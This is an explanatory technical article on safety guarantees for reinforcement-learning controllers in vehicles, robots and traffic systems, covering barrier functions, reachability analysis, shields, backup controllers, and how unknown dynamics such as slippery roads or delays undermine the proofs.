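# Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning in vehicles, robots and traffic control when the dynamics are unknown

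## What a safety guarantee is and why vehicles, robots and traffic systems need one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to get high scores more often. Engineers use it to train software that drives cars, moves robots and sets speed limits on highways. A safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that the software meets a stated safety requirement in every system that satisfies a list of assumptions. The assumptions are the difficult part because they have to describe how the car, robot or traffic responds to an action, and people often choose reinforcement learning because they cannot describe that completely.

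### A learned cruise controller

A real cruise controller illustrates most of the terms used here. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller trained for Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. It is designed to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic wastes fuel by repeatedly braking and speeding up.

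The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that matters for what happens next, which here means the positions and speeds of all the cars. The controller observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead, the gap between the two, and target speeds for the next kilometre of road. An action is an acceleration between −3 m/s² (braking) and 1.5 m/s². The dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state from the present state and the action. For a cruise controller, they include how the car responds to its engine and brakes and how the driver in front behaves. A policy is the rule the controller uses to choose an action from what it observes. Here it is a small neural network.

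The reward is a score that falls at each step with the fuel that the car and the 24 simulated drivers behind it burn, with harsh acceleration, with a gap outside a permitted range, and with an overly long gap. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The learning algorithm trained the policy in a simulator that replays recorded drives from I-24. In each of 2,500 rounds, it let the policy drive, compared the rewards that followed different actions, and shifted the network towards the actions that scored higher. With the controller in 4% of the simulated cars, average fuel economy rose by 15 to 20% on the recording with the worst waves and by 4 to 6% on one where traffic mostly flowed freely.

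The reward combines a penalty for danger with other penalties. With the weights that Lichtlé and colleagues chose, each step at a forbidden gap subtracts 0.6 points and each step of full braking subtracts 0.18. A policy that maximises the total can therefore accept the larger penalty if it gains enough elsewhere. To prevent this, the researchers added a fixed rule that overrides the network and brakes the car at 3 m/s² whenever the estimated time to collision drops to six seconds. They chose the numbers in this rule heuristically, so having the rule does not prove that the car is safe.

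Learned controllers of this kind are already used outside simulation. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) mentions a November 2022 test of 100 cars with learned controllers on the I-24 highway. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists reinforcement learning among the methods that train the company's driverless cars. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained whole-body movements for a Unitree G1 humanoid and collision-free flight for a small drone. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 learned controllers that have set the speed limits on 17 miles of I-24 since March 2024. In each case, much of the attraction is that a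 program can learn a good response from experience, even though nobody can write down an accurate equation for a line of human drivers or for a foot landing on uneven ground.

### Why a good average is not enough

Reinforcement learning maximises an expected score, which is an average over many runs. This suits a game-playing program, because a lost game does no damage and the next one starts from the same position, but a car cannot start again after hitting a pedestrian. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that conventional algorithms depend on ergodicity, the property that some policy leads from any state to any other. This property does not hold when an action does damage that the system cannot undo.

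The risk often falls on people who do not benefit. A driverless car may shorten the average journey for its passengers, who chose to ride in it, but a cyclist injured by the car did not choose that risk and gains nothing from the shorter journeys.

Dangerous moments are also scarce in the data. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this scarcity as a central obstacle to safe driving with deep learning, and its 2022 preprint quantifies the effect. A learning algorithm estimates from a sample of driving which way to adjust the network. If only one moment in a million carries information about crashes, the variance of that estimate is at least a million times that of an estimate that leaves out the uninformative moments. Because variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, matching the second estimate's precision takes about a million times as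 much driving. This result assumes that uninformative moments add as much noise as informative ones, which is most plausible early in training. Liu and Feng put the human rate at roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, the more than 200 million driverless miles in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) would contain about two. Waymo accepts that no fleet can meet every rare case on the road, and it trains and tests in simulations where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car.

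Reinforcement learning also relies on trial and error. A policy at the start of training acts more or less at random, and even a fairly good one has to try actions with uncertain results to find better ones. Krasowski (2024) states in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Munich, that random exploration contradicts any guarantee of safety. This is a main reason most such training still happens in simulation.

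Putting safety into the reward does not guarantee it. In the Nashville speed-limit project, the rule was simple. US standards for road signs let the speed limit drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next when traffic ahead is slowing, so 70, 60, 50 is legal and 70, 50, 30 is not. Zhang and colleagues included a reward term that favours smooth reductions but found that violations could still occur, so they added a filter that removes the illegal speeds before the policy chooses.

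### Three strengths of guarantee

The sign rule is an example of a safety specification, a precise statement of what must never happen, or may happen only with a stated probability. It is unusually easy to enforce because it concerns only the numbers on the signs, which the controller sets itself. A program does not need to know how drivers respond. "Do not hit the car in front" is harder to enforce, because whether an acceleration now ends in a collision depends on the dynamics over the next several seconds.

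Writing the specification is hard. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, collects several competing definitions of a safe agent. One requires that the agent never enter a state that people have labelled unsafe. Another requires that it can always return to the states it has visited, so that every mistake is reversible. A robot that slides into a harmless ditch and cannot climb out meets the first definition but not the second. Krasowski adds that a loosely drawn specification can leave only trivial behaviour provably safe, such as standing still at a city intersection. The amount of useful behaviour a rule allows is usually called its permissiveness.

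Guarantees also differ in strength. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels, and most of the literature fits on this scale.

The weakest level includes a limit on expected cost. The designer assigns a cost c to each step, for instance 1 if the gap is too small and 0 otherwise, and requires that the average total over a run of T steps stays below a threshold d:

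E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Many training methods use this form, which turns the problem into a constrained Markov decision process. It limits only the average over runs, so a single run can exceed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem with two actions. "Left" earns a point and does one unit of damage, and "right" ends the run. If the limit on expected damage is 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages exactly 5, but one run in six ends with no damage and about one in 38 ends with 20 units or more. Under the stricter rule that damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then ends the run.

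The next level is a limit on the probability of violation:

P(the system enters an unsafe state at any step from 1 to T) ≤ δ

Here a single unsafe step makes the whole run count as unsafe, and the guarantee concerns the share of runs with no unsafe steps. As Wachi and colleagues note, the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer can therefore cap the probability at 1% by holding the expected number to 0.01, which is much easier for a learning algorithm to handle. However, this can make the controller far more cautious than the specification requires. If a car that gets too close typically stays too close for 50 steps, an expected number of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of only 0.02%. Partly for this reason, Mestres and colleagues work with the probability directly. The two formulations are not equivalent, and a robot's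 operator usually wants to specify a limit on the share of runs that involve a collision.

For the strongest level of guarantee, the designer fixes a set of disturbances and proves that the system stays safe at every step under any sequence of them. A disturbance is any influence on the system that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or the braking of the car ahead. This worst-case guarantee requires a limit on how strong the disturbances can be. If the model lets gusts follow a bell curve, arbitrarily strong gusts have some small probability, and, as Krasowski notes, only a probabilistic guarantee is available.

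Krasowski illustrates the levels with a car that must pass a moving obstacle on the way to a goal. Under soft constraints, such as the expected-cost limit, the car clips the obstacle. Under a probability limit, it stays clear of the region where the obstacle will be with high confidence. Under a worst-case guarantee, it slows down, lets the obstacle go by and arrives later.

### How long the guarantee lasts

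Probabilities of failure need a time span, and leaving it out can make a poor guarantee look excellent. Take a controller that acts ten times a second and has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation at each step. An hour contains 36,000 steps. The chance of at least one violation in the hour is at most the sum of the chances at each step:

36,000 × 0.000001 = 0.036, or 3.6%

If the steps are independent, the exact probability is 3.54%, so the bound is close. The bound reaches 36% after ten hours and passes 100% after about 28 hours, at which point it is no longer informative. A designer who relies only on this sum and wants at most a one-in-a-million chance of a violation per hour needs a violation probability of at most about 3 in 100 billion per step.

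Papers use "probabilistic guarantee" to mean different things. Brunke and colleagues define their middle level of safety as a condition on each time step, whereas the joint chance constraint in Wachi and colleagues' survey covers the whole run. For the same probability bound, the per-step condition can allow a higher chance of a violation during the run, by a factor as large as the number of steps. An average over time is weaker still. At ten steps per second, a policy that is safe in 99.9% of steps on average could be unsafe for 36 steps, or 3.6 seconds, of every hour, and so never complete an hour without a violation. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows formally that safety on average over the steps is necessary but not sufficient for safety over the run. The paper tightens the requirement on the average enough to ensure safety over the whole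 run, up to a time horizon that the designer picks in advance.

Guarantees also differ in whether they cover training or only the finished policy. Many methods aim only at the finished policy. Krasowski observes that methods with soft constraints usually end with a safer policy but are typically unsafe during training, especially in the first runs. This does no harm in a simulator, but a robot that learns on real hardware needs a guarantee that covers every policy that ever controls it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore defines safety during learning as requiring each policy selected for execution to respect the expected-cost limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is stricter, requiring constraints to hold with probability one even during training.

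Failure probabilities add up over training updates, as they do over longer time spans. Mestres and colleagues prove that each policy update keeps the violation of the safety constraint within a small margin, except with some small probability. If that probability is one in 100,000 per update, the guarantee holds across a thousand updates with 99% confidence. They report that their humanoid and drone experiments did not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

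### Guarantees are conditional, and the condition concerns the dynamics

That gap between theorem and hardware is common because a guarantee depends on its assumptions. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, makes the same point about verification, which needs a model accurate enough to support claims about the controller. The proof then holds for the model, and it holds for the real machine only to the extent that the machine satisfies the model's assumptions.

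Those assumptions are considerable for a cruise controller. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) trains a similar car-following policy and lists what may vary between cars or from day to day: the vehicle's mass, air resistance, engine strength, engine response time and tyre grip. Passengers change the mass and rain changes the grip. The driver in front is a larger problem. Krasowski writes that engineers often have a model of the vehicle, or can estimate one from recorded drives, but models of other road users are much harder to obtain because their future movements are uncertain.

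The designer has to rule out some possibilities, and needs grounds for doing so. A guarantee that allowed for every load, road surface and manoeuvre that physics permits would hold almost anywhere, but it would leave the controller almost nothing to do, because few actions are safe under all those conditions.

Data can provide some of those grounds, but only for one of the two kinds of uncertainty involved. Brunke and colleagues use separate terms for them in their equations. One term represents noise, the random variation that remains however long anyone studies the system, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. The other represents epistemic uncertainty, the part of the dynamics that the designer does not yet know and that a learner can estimate. The next gust of wind is noise. The grip of a given set of tyres on a given road is unknown at first, but a few seconds of braking will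 reveal much of it. Sometimes the kind of uncertainty depends on the sensors. The sudden braking of the car ahead is effectively random for a controller that detects only that car, but much less so for one that also receives data on the traffic beyond it.

A guarantee for a learned model may therefore contain two probabilities. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits a cost averaged over the noise, and separately states the confidence that this limit holds, given the randomness of the learning process. Suppose a similar method guarantees at most a 1% chance of collision per trip, with 95% confidence that the learned model is adequate. The guarantee doesn't apply in the other 5% of cases, so the overall chance of a collision on a given trip could be as high as about 6%. More data reduces the 5% but not the 1%.

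The two parts also behave differently over time. Noise varies from step to step, so a gust that pushes a drone towards a wall may be followed by one that pushes it back. An error in the estimated tyre grip has the same direction at every step, and in every car that runs the same software on the same wet road.

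## How a guarantee is proved when the dynamics are known

A proof is easiest to follow when nothing about the system is in doubt. Suppose a car approaches a stop line. Its state consists of its distance d from the line and its speed v. The action is an acceleration a, and the brakes cannot push a below −b. The safety specification is that d never becomes negative. The dynamics take two lines:

d changes at the rate −v
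v changes at the rate a

The second line makes the strong assumption that the car delivers whatever acceleration the controller commands, immediately and on any surface. Each step of the proof relies on these two lines, the limit b, or both.

### The states from which the car can stop

A car that brakes at a constant b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it comes to rest. This formula follows from the dynamics, which enter the proof here for the first time. Subtracting the stopping distance from the available distance gives the margin

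h = d − v²/(2b)

and the car can stop in time exactly when h is at least zero. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that manage 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 33.3 m. If the line is 50 m away, h is 16.7 m.

The condition h ≥ 0 is stricter than not having crossed the line. A car 20 m from the line at the same speed has not crossed it, but needs 13.3 m more than that to stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) works through the same problem with a wall instead of a line, and calls such states inevitable collisions.

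The next step is to show that a car with h ≥ 0 can keep it that way. Differentiating h, and using the dynamics a second time, gives

dh/dt = −v − va/b = −v(1 + a/b)

Under full braking, a equals −b, the bracket is zero, and h stays constant. For example, after one second of full braking the car has covered 17 m and slowed to 14 m/s. It has 33 m left and needs 16.3 m to stop, so the margin is still 16.7 m. Once the car is at rest, it stays at rest. The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form an invariant set, which means that a suitable controller can keep the system in the set once it is inside. A driver who holds down the accelerator will leave the set. In this example it is also the largest invariant set that respects the line, because from any state outside it the car will overrun the line whatever the controller does.

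### From an invariant set to a filter on actions

So far the proof covers only a car that brakes immediately and stays stopped. A useful guarantee has to let the learned policy choose actions most of the time.

Mitio Nagumo showed in 1942 that, under mild conditions, a set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at the boundary, where h = 0. This is awkward as a rule for a controller because it applies only at the boundary, and a system controlled in discrete steps can cross the boundary between steps. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere would fix that but would be far too restrictive. By the equation above, it means a ≤ −b, so a car half a kilometre from the line would have to brake as hard as it could.

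Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, adopt a condition between these two:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin h can shrink no faster than α times its current value, so at time t it is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. If an action that keeps to this limit is always available, h is called a control barrier function, or barrier function for short.

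Substituting the car's dynamics and dividing by v, for a moving car, turns the condition into a limit on the action:

a ≤ −b + αbh/v

With α = 0.5 per second and the numbers above, the second term is 0.5 × 6 × 16.7 / 20 = 2.5, so the filter permits an acceleration of at most −3.5 m/s². If the neural network proposes −4 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged, but if the network proposes to coast, the filter brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead. If the car then brakes only as hard as the filter requires, its deceleration never exceeds about 4.5 m/s². After four seconds it is about 3 m from the line and moving at about 3 m/s, and it creeps the rest of the way.

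A robot with a dozen motors needs a little more machinery, because many different corrections would satisfy the condition. The usual filter picks the one closest to the proposed action u_p:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

In the models that these filters use, dh/dt depends linearly on the action, so this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. The formulation has changed little in a decade, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) still starts from it. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) used such a filter to correct the actions of two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and tested it on a balancing pendulum and car-following.

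The constant α controls how early the filter intervenes. A car set to hold 20 m/s reaches the limit when h falls to v/α, which happens 73 m from the line for α = 0.5, 53 m for α = 1 and 43 m for α = 2. All three values are equally safe in the model, but the larger ones are more permissive and leave hard braking until later. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a similar tunable parameter for controllers that act in discrete steps, where it limits the fraction of the margin that one step may use up. At ten steps per second, α = 0.5 corresponds to about 5% per step.

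Choosing h is the hard part. If the designer had used the plain distance, h = d, then dh/dt would be −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. The stopping-distance term brings the acceleration into dh/dt. It also ensures that full braking always satisfies the filter's limit, because the limit is never below −b as long as h ≥ 0. This step relies on the dynamics a third time, since it assumes that b is available in every state of the set. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, call constructing a barrier function that respects such actuator limits the main difficulty of the approach. In case h is chosen badly, Cheng and colleagues let their program violate the condition, at a very large penalty, when the motors cannot meet it. The guarantee then covers a correspondingly larger set of states.

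### Computing the safe set as a game

For a stop line, the designer can derive h from school physics. For a drone in gusty wind or two cars at a junction, there may be no formula for h, and the designer has to compute the safe set numerically. The most general method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a game between two players. One chooses the control to keep the system out of the unsafe states, while the other chooses the disturbance, within fixed bounds, to force the system into them.

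At every instant the second player, the disturbance, sees the first player's choice before moving. Real wind does not respond to the pilot's choices, but the disturbance moves second because a worst-case guarantee has to hold against the worst gust the bounds allow for whatever the pilot does.

The solution is a value function V, which gives each state the smallest safety margin over the time horizon if both players play optimally. If V is positive, the controller can keep the system out of the unsafe set throughout, and if V is zero or less, the disturbance can force the system in, as summarized in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026). The states with V ≤ 0 make up the backward reachable tube.

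A computer finds V by working backwards from the end of the horizon. At the end, V is just the current margin g, which for the car is the distance d. One step earlier it is

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of V_next(f(x, action, disturbance)) }

and so on, back to the present. The function f is the dynamics, so they enter at every state, for every action and at every time step, together with the bounds on the disturbance. In continuous time the same recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

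In the stop-line example, V = h if there are no disturbances and the horizon is long enough for the car to stop. Now suppose a tailwind or a downhill slope pushes the car forward with up to 1 m/s². The worst case is a constant push at that maximum, which reduces net braking to 5 m/s², lengthens the stopping distance to 40 m and lowers the value from 16.7 m to 10 m.

The calculation also gives the controller's best action in each state, so it provides a complete filter. The learned policy controls the system while V is well above zero, and the computed action takes over near the boundary. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, describes such filters as minimally restrictive because they do not override the policy in the interior of the safe set.

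Computing V becomes impractical as state variables are added, because the standard method stores V on a grid and each new variable multiplies the number of grid points. With 100 values per variable, the stop-line example needs 10,000 points. A drone model with six variables needs a trillion, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and one with ten variables would need 400 million terabytes. A computer a hundred times as powerful could handle only one more variable.

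Some systems have a structure that avoids this problem. Bansal and colleagues describe a decomposition of the dynamics into smaller, overlapping subsystems, which researchers have used to compute sets for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. Another approach replaces the grid with a neural network that approximates V in far less memory. The approximation then needs its own proof, because overestimating V in part of the state space would lead to unsafe states being classified as safe. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) is part of current work on such proofs.

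### Shields for discrete systems

Many decisions are discrete, such as whether to change lane or open a valve. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied an older computer science method for such decisions to reinforcement learning. It uses a shield, a component that checks each action a learned policy proposes and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. In the paper's running example, a 100-litre hot water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

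The designer first writes these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, among them G for "at every step from now on" and X for "at the next step". With steps of one second, two of the rules are:

G(level < 100)
G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The second formula requires that whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. Both formulas are safety formulas. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines these as formulas for which every violation has a finite witness, an initial stretch of the run after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. "The tank is eventually full" is not a safety formula, because after any finite stretch the tank might still fill later.

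Software then translates the formulas into an automaton, a state machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state as soon as a rule is broken. The automaton keeps track of the history that the rules depend on. For example, whether the valve may close now depends on how long it has been open, which the water level does not show. Pairing each state of the tank with a state of the automaton turns a rule about histories into a rule about states, so the problem is again to avoid the bad states.

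Alshiekh and colleagues model the tank's dynamics by assuming an inflow of between 1 and 2 litres per second while the valve is open, no inflow while it is closed, and an outflow of between 0 and 1 litre per second. The shield needs only a list of what can happen after each action, without probabilities. This list may be coarse as long as it includes everything the real tank can do. Combining the list with the automaton gives a game of 602 states between the controller and the environment.

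To solve the game, the algorithm first removes every state that violates the specification. It then removes any state in which every available action might lead to a removed state, and repeats this second step until there are no more states to remove.

A toy version of the stop line shows why one pass is not enough. Measure distance in cells and speed in cells per step, up to three. At each step the car changes its speed by at most one and then moves. A car on the line at speed 2 must move at least one cell past it, so the first pass removes that state. A car two cells before the line at speed 3 can brake to speed 2 and stay within the rules by landing exactly on the line, but this puts it in the state that the first pass removed. The second pass therefore removes the earlier state as well. The process then stops, and the remaining states form the winning region, the discrete counterpart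 of the invariant set. The shield blocks every action that might leave this region. At speed 3, the car must slow down when it is five cells from the line but may keep its speed when it is six cells away.

For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds. At 2 litres per second with no outflow, the level could rise by 6 litres in that time, reaching the forbidden 100 if the valve opened at 94 but only 99 if it opened at 93.

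Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the designer's list, that action could lead to a violation that no later choice would prevent. They describe shields that remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, as the filter on the Nashville speed signs does, and shields that let the policy choose and then replace the action if it is unsafe. The second kind has the advantage of working with a policy that has already been trained and was not designed for a shield.

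### Backup controllers

A designer who lacks a formula for h and the computing power for a grid may still know one manoeuvre that ends safely. A car can brake to a standstill, and a drone can stop and hover. A backup controller is a simple, trusted controller that carries out such a manoeuvre when the learned policy's next action cannot be shown to be safe.

According to Kim and colleagues, the proof has two requirements. First, a small set of states, such as standing still before the line, must be known to be invariant under the backup controller. Second, the backup controller must bring the system from the state in question to this set within a fixed time, without breaking the specification on the way. Software can check the second requirement by simulating a single manoeuvre, without a grid.

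In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates one step of the proposed action followed by the full backup manoeuvre. Suppose a policy proposes to hold 20 m/s and the filter runs every 0.1 seconds. At 36 m from the line, the step would leave the car with 34 m, more than the 33.3 m it needs to stop, so the filter accepts the action. At 35 m, the step would leave only 33 m, so the filter rejects the action and brakes at once, stopping the car 1.7 m before the line. The guarantee follows by induction if the car begins in a state from which the backup works, because each accepted step ends in another such state and the previous backup plan is still valid after a rejected step. The proof uses the dynamics both in the simulation and in the claim that the final set is invariant, which for a car stopped on a hill means that the brakes hold.

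This filter does nothing until the last moment and then brakes at the full 6 m/s², while the barrier filter would have started braking gently much earlier. Hobbs and colleagues mention machinery wear and passenger discomfort as drawbacks of abrupt switching.

Kim and colleagues point out a subtler drawback. The filter checks whether the backup manoeuvre would be safe, not whether the policy would be. If a car is halfway through a swerve around a parked van, and braking a tenth of a second later might slide it into the van, the filter blocks the policy from continuing even though finishing the swerve would be safe. The gatekeeper algorithm reduces this problem by also testing later times for switching to the backup. If the car could complete the swerve and then brake safely, gatekeeper allows the policy to continue.

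### Why the proof covers any learned policy

None of these proofs depends on how the policy works, so the policy can be anything, including a neural network or a human. The bound on the car's acceleration holds whatever the policy proposes, and the shield's winning region depends only on the specification and the list of possible transitions. The engineers verify only the filter, or the backup controller together with the switch.

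The US Air Force has in effect tested that last case. Since 2014 its F-16s have carried an automatic system that predicts whether a recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground and, when it is almost too late, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without needing a model of how an unconscious pilot behaves.

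Verifying the learned policy itself would be much harder. Krasowski explains that it would require checking the network's response in every possible traffic situation and repeating the check after each training update. A filter checks only the current state and needs no new proof when the network changes, so its guarantee also holds during training.

When a shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm needs a rule for which action to credit with the result. Alshiekh and colleagues consider giving the blocked action either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. Neither method guarantees that the policy will be safe by itself, so the shield has to stay on after training. Cheng and colleagues found it better to update the policy around the corrected action, since otherwise the algorithm keeps learning about a region of the state space that the filter prevents it from entering.

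According to *Physical AI*, a filter also needs sufficiently fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails to find an answer. Engineers can test whether a system meets these requirements. The proof's dependence on the dynamics is more fundamental, because if the brakes deliver less deceleration than the 6 m/s² in the formula, the proof no longer covers the car.

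## How unknown dynamics break the proof, and what no learner can guarantee

The proof for the stop-line car put the limit of the brakes at 6 m/s², a fair figure for a dry road. Suppose the road is slippery and the tyres can deliver only 3 m/s². The car approaches at 20 m/s and starts full braking 33.3 m from the line, the last point at which the proof allows it to. Its speed v at the line satisfies

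v² = 20² − 2 × 3 × 33.3 = 200

so it crosses at 14.1 m/s, or 51 km/h, and comes to rest 33.3 m beyond the line.

The theorem is still valid, because it covers only cars that can brake at 6 m/s². Its proof fails for a car that can brake at only 3 m/s², because full braking no longer holds the margin h constant. The rate of change of h is −v(1 + a/b). With a = −3 instead of −6, this equals −v/2 instead of zero, so the margin shrinks by half a metre for every metre the car travels.

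Braking earlier does not necessarily help. With α = 0.5, the barrier filter begins to brake 73 m from the line, and a car that braked fully from there would stop in time even at 3 m/s². But the filter brakes gently at first and later needs harder braking than the road allows, so the car still crosses the line at about 6.5 m/s.

A guarantee that assumes braking at 3 m/s² holds on both roads, but the car must then allow 66.7 m to stop on either one. Fifty metres from the line, the highest permitted speed drops from 24.5 m/s to 17.3 m/s. Planning for ice, where braking is perhaps 1 m/s², would raise the stopping distance to 200 m.

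### Six sources of model error

Model error is the difference between the dynamics assumed in a proof and those of the real system. It has several sources, and a remedy for one may not reduce the error from another.

In the braking example, the equation has the right form but one wrong parameter. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a similar test with a controller that avoids obstacles at 4 m/s. The training data came from a surface with a friction coefficient of 1.0, and the test lowered the friction without changing the models. Across 16 obstacle layouts, the planner alone was unsafe in 3 at a friction of 0.85 and in 7 at 0.70. With a safety filter, it was unsafe in 0 and 1. The filter also relied on the old friction value, and had to relax its own condition in 1.0 to 1.4% of steps, compared with 0.16% at the original friction. With only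 16 layouts, the difference at 0.70 could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Sometimes the equation lacks a term, and no choice of parameters can correct it. When a drone flies close to the ground, the air disturbed by its rotors changes their thrust. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) simulates a quadrotor with a formula for this effect. With the parameters used there, thrust changes by about 25% at a height of 10 cm and 0.25% at 1 m. A model without this term could fit data from higher up very well but would predict thrust poorly during landing.

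Control engineers have older remedies for both problems, and Brunke and colleagues describe their limits. Adaptive control re-estimates the parameters during operation, but the designer has to know the form of the equation they appear in. Robust control uses one fixed controller for every disturbance within a bound and can treat missing physics as a disturbance, but it works mainly for systems whose known part is linear.

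Disturbances can also be larger than the proof allows. The 40 m stopping distance calculated earlier for a car on a slope holds only if the slope adds at most 1 m/s², roughly a 10% gradient. On a hill twice as steep, the net braking is 4 m/s², and a car that starts to brake 40 m from the line crosses it at 8.9 m/s.

The equations so far assume that each command takes effect immediately, which makes delay easy to overlook. If the brakes respond half a second late, the car travels 10 m at full speed before it starts to slow, and crosses the line at 11 m/s even on the dry road. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, simulated a cruise controller whose commands took effect after 1.2 seconds. A filter designed for no delay broke its limits on both following distance and acceleration, since a controller that brakes late has to brake harder. A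 filter designed for a 0.6-second delay still broke the distance limit. A filter that applied the barrier condition to the car's predicted state 1.2 seconds ahead kept the car within both limits.

A model may also leave out part of the state. After a long descent, a lorry's brakes are hot and work less well, so it needs more distance to stop than a lorry with cool brakes at the same speed. A model that contains only distance and speed can represent this difference only as noise, even though hot brakes stay weak for the whole stop.

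Finally, the dynamics can change over time. Tyres wear, a drone's battery weakens during a flight, and rain can begin between two junctions. A large store of old data is then harmful because it makes the estimate look precise even though the true value has changed.

These errors also compound. With braking of 3 m/s², a downhill push of 1 m/s² and a half-second delay, the car travels 10 m before the brakes respond and another 100 m before it stops. The total of 110 m is more than three times the 33.3 m in the proof, although none of the three conditions is unusual.

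### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

An obvious response is to let the car learn how well it brakes. But to learn this it has to brake, and it makes its first attempt before it has learned anything. A system with a single number as its state shows when this is a problem:

x' = 2x + θu

Here x is the current state, x' is the next state, and u is an action between −2 and 2. Safety requires x to stay between −1 and 1. The constant θ is either +1 or −1, and the learner does not know which, as with a motor that may be wired backwards. Without any action, the state doubles at every step.

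A learner that knew θ could stay safe from any safe starting state, because the action u = −2x/θ brings the system to zero in one step. A learner that does not know θ and starts at x = 0.6 has no first action that is safe for both possible values of θ. Doing nothing leads to 1.2, which is unsafe. A positive action makes this worse if θ is +1, and a negative action makes it worse if θ is −1.

Choosing at random does not solve the problem. The safe actions lie between −2 and −0.2 if θ = +1, and between 0.2 and 2 if θ = −1. Since the ranges do not overlap, the learner's chances of success in the two cases add up to at most 100%. For at least one value of θ, it therefore fails half the time or more. This is true of every learning algorithm, whatever its computing power.

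From x = 0.4, however, the learner can find θ safely. The small action u = 0.1 leads to 0.9 if θ is +1 and to 0.7 if θ is −1. Both states are within the limit, and the learner can infer θ from the result and bring the system to zero at the next step. This experiment is safe because doing nothing would lead only to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 of slack before the limit.

Waiting can cost the learner its chance to experiment safely. If it does nothing at 0.4, the state moves to 0.8, where no action is safe for both values of θ, and the learner has gained no information about θ. Noise also shrinks the region where a safe and informative experiment exists. Without noise, this region lies between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. If an unpredictable disturbance of up to 0.1 acts at every step, the experiment must be large enough for its effect to be distinguishable from the disturbance, and the limits shrink to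 −0.4 and 0.4.

A car far from the line has slack of this kind and can test its brakes, but it learns less from a gentle test than the learner in the example does. Braking at 1 m/s² shows only that the road allows a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², so the car has to brake at 3 m/s² to find out that the road allows 3 m/s².

### How much a learner has to know in advance

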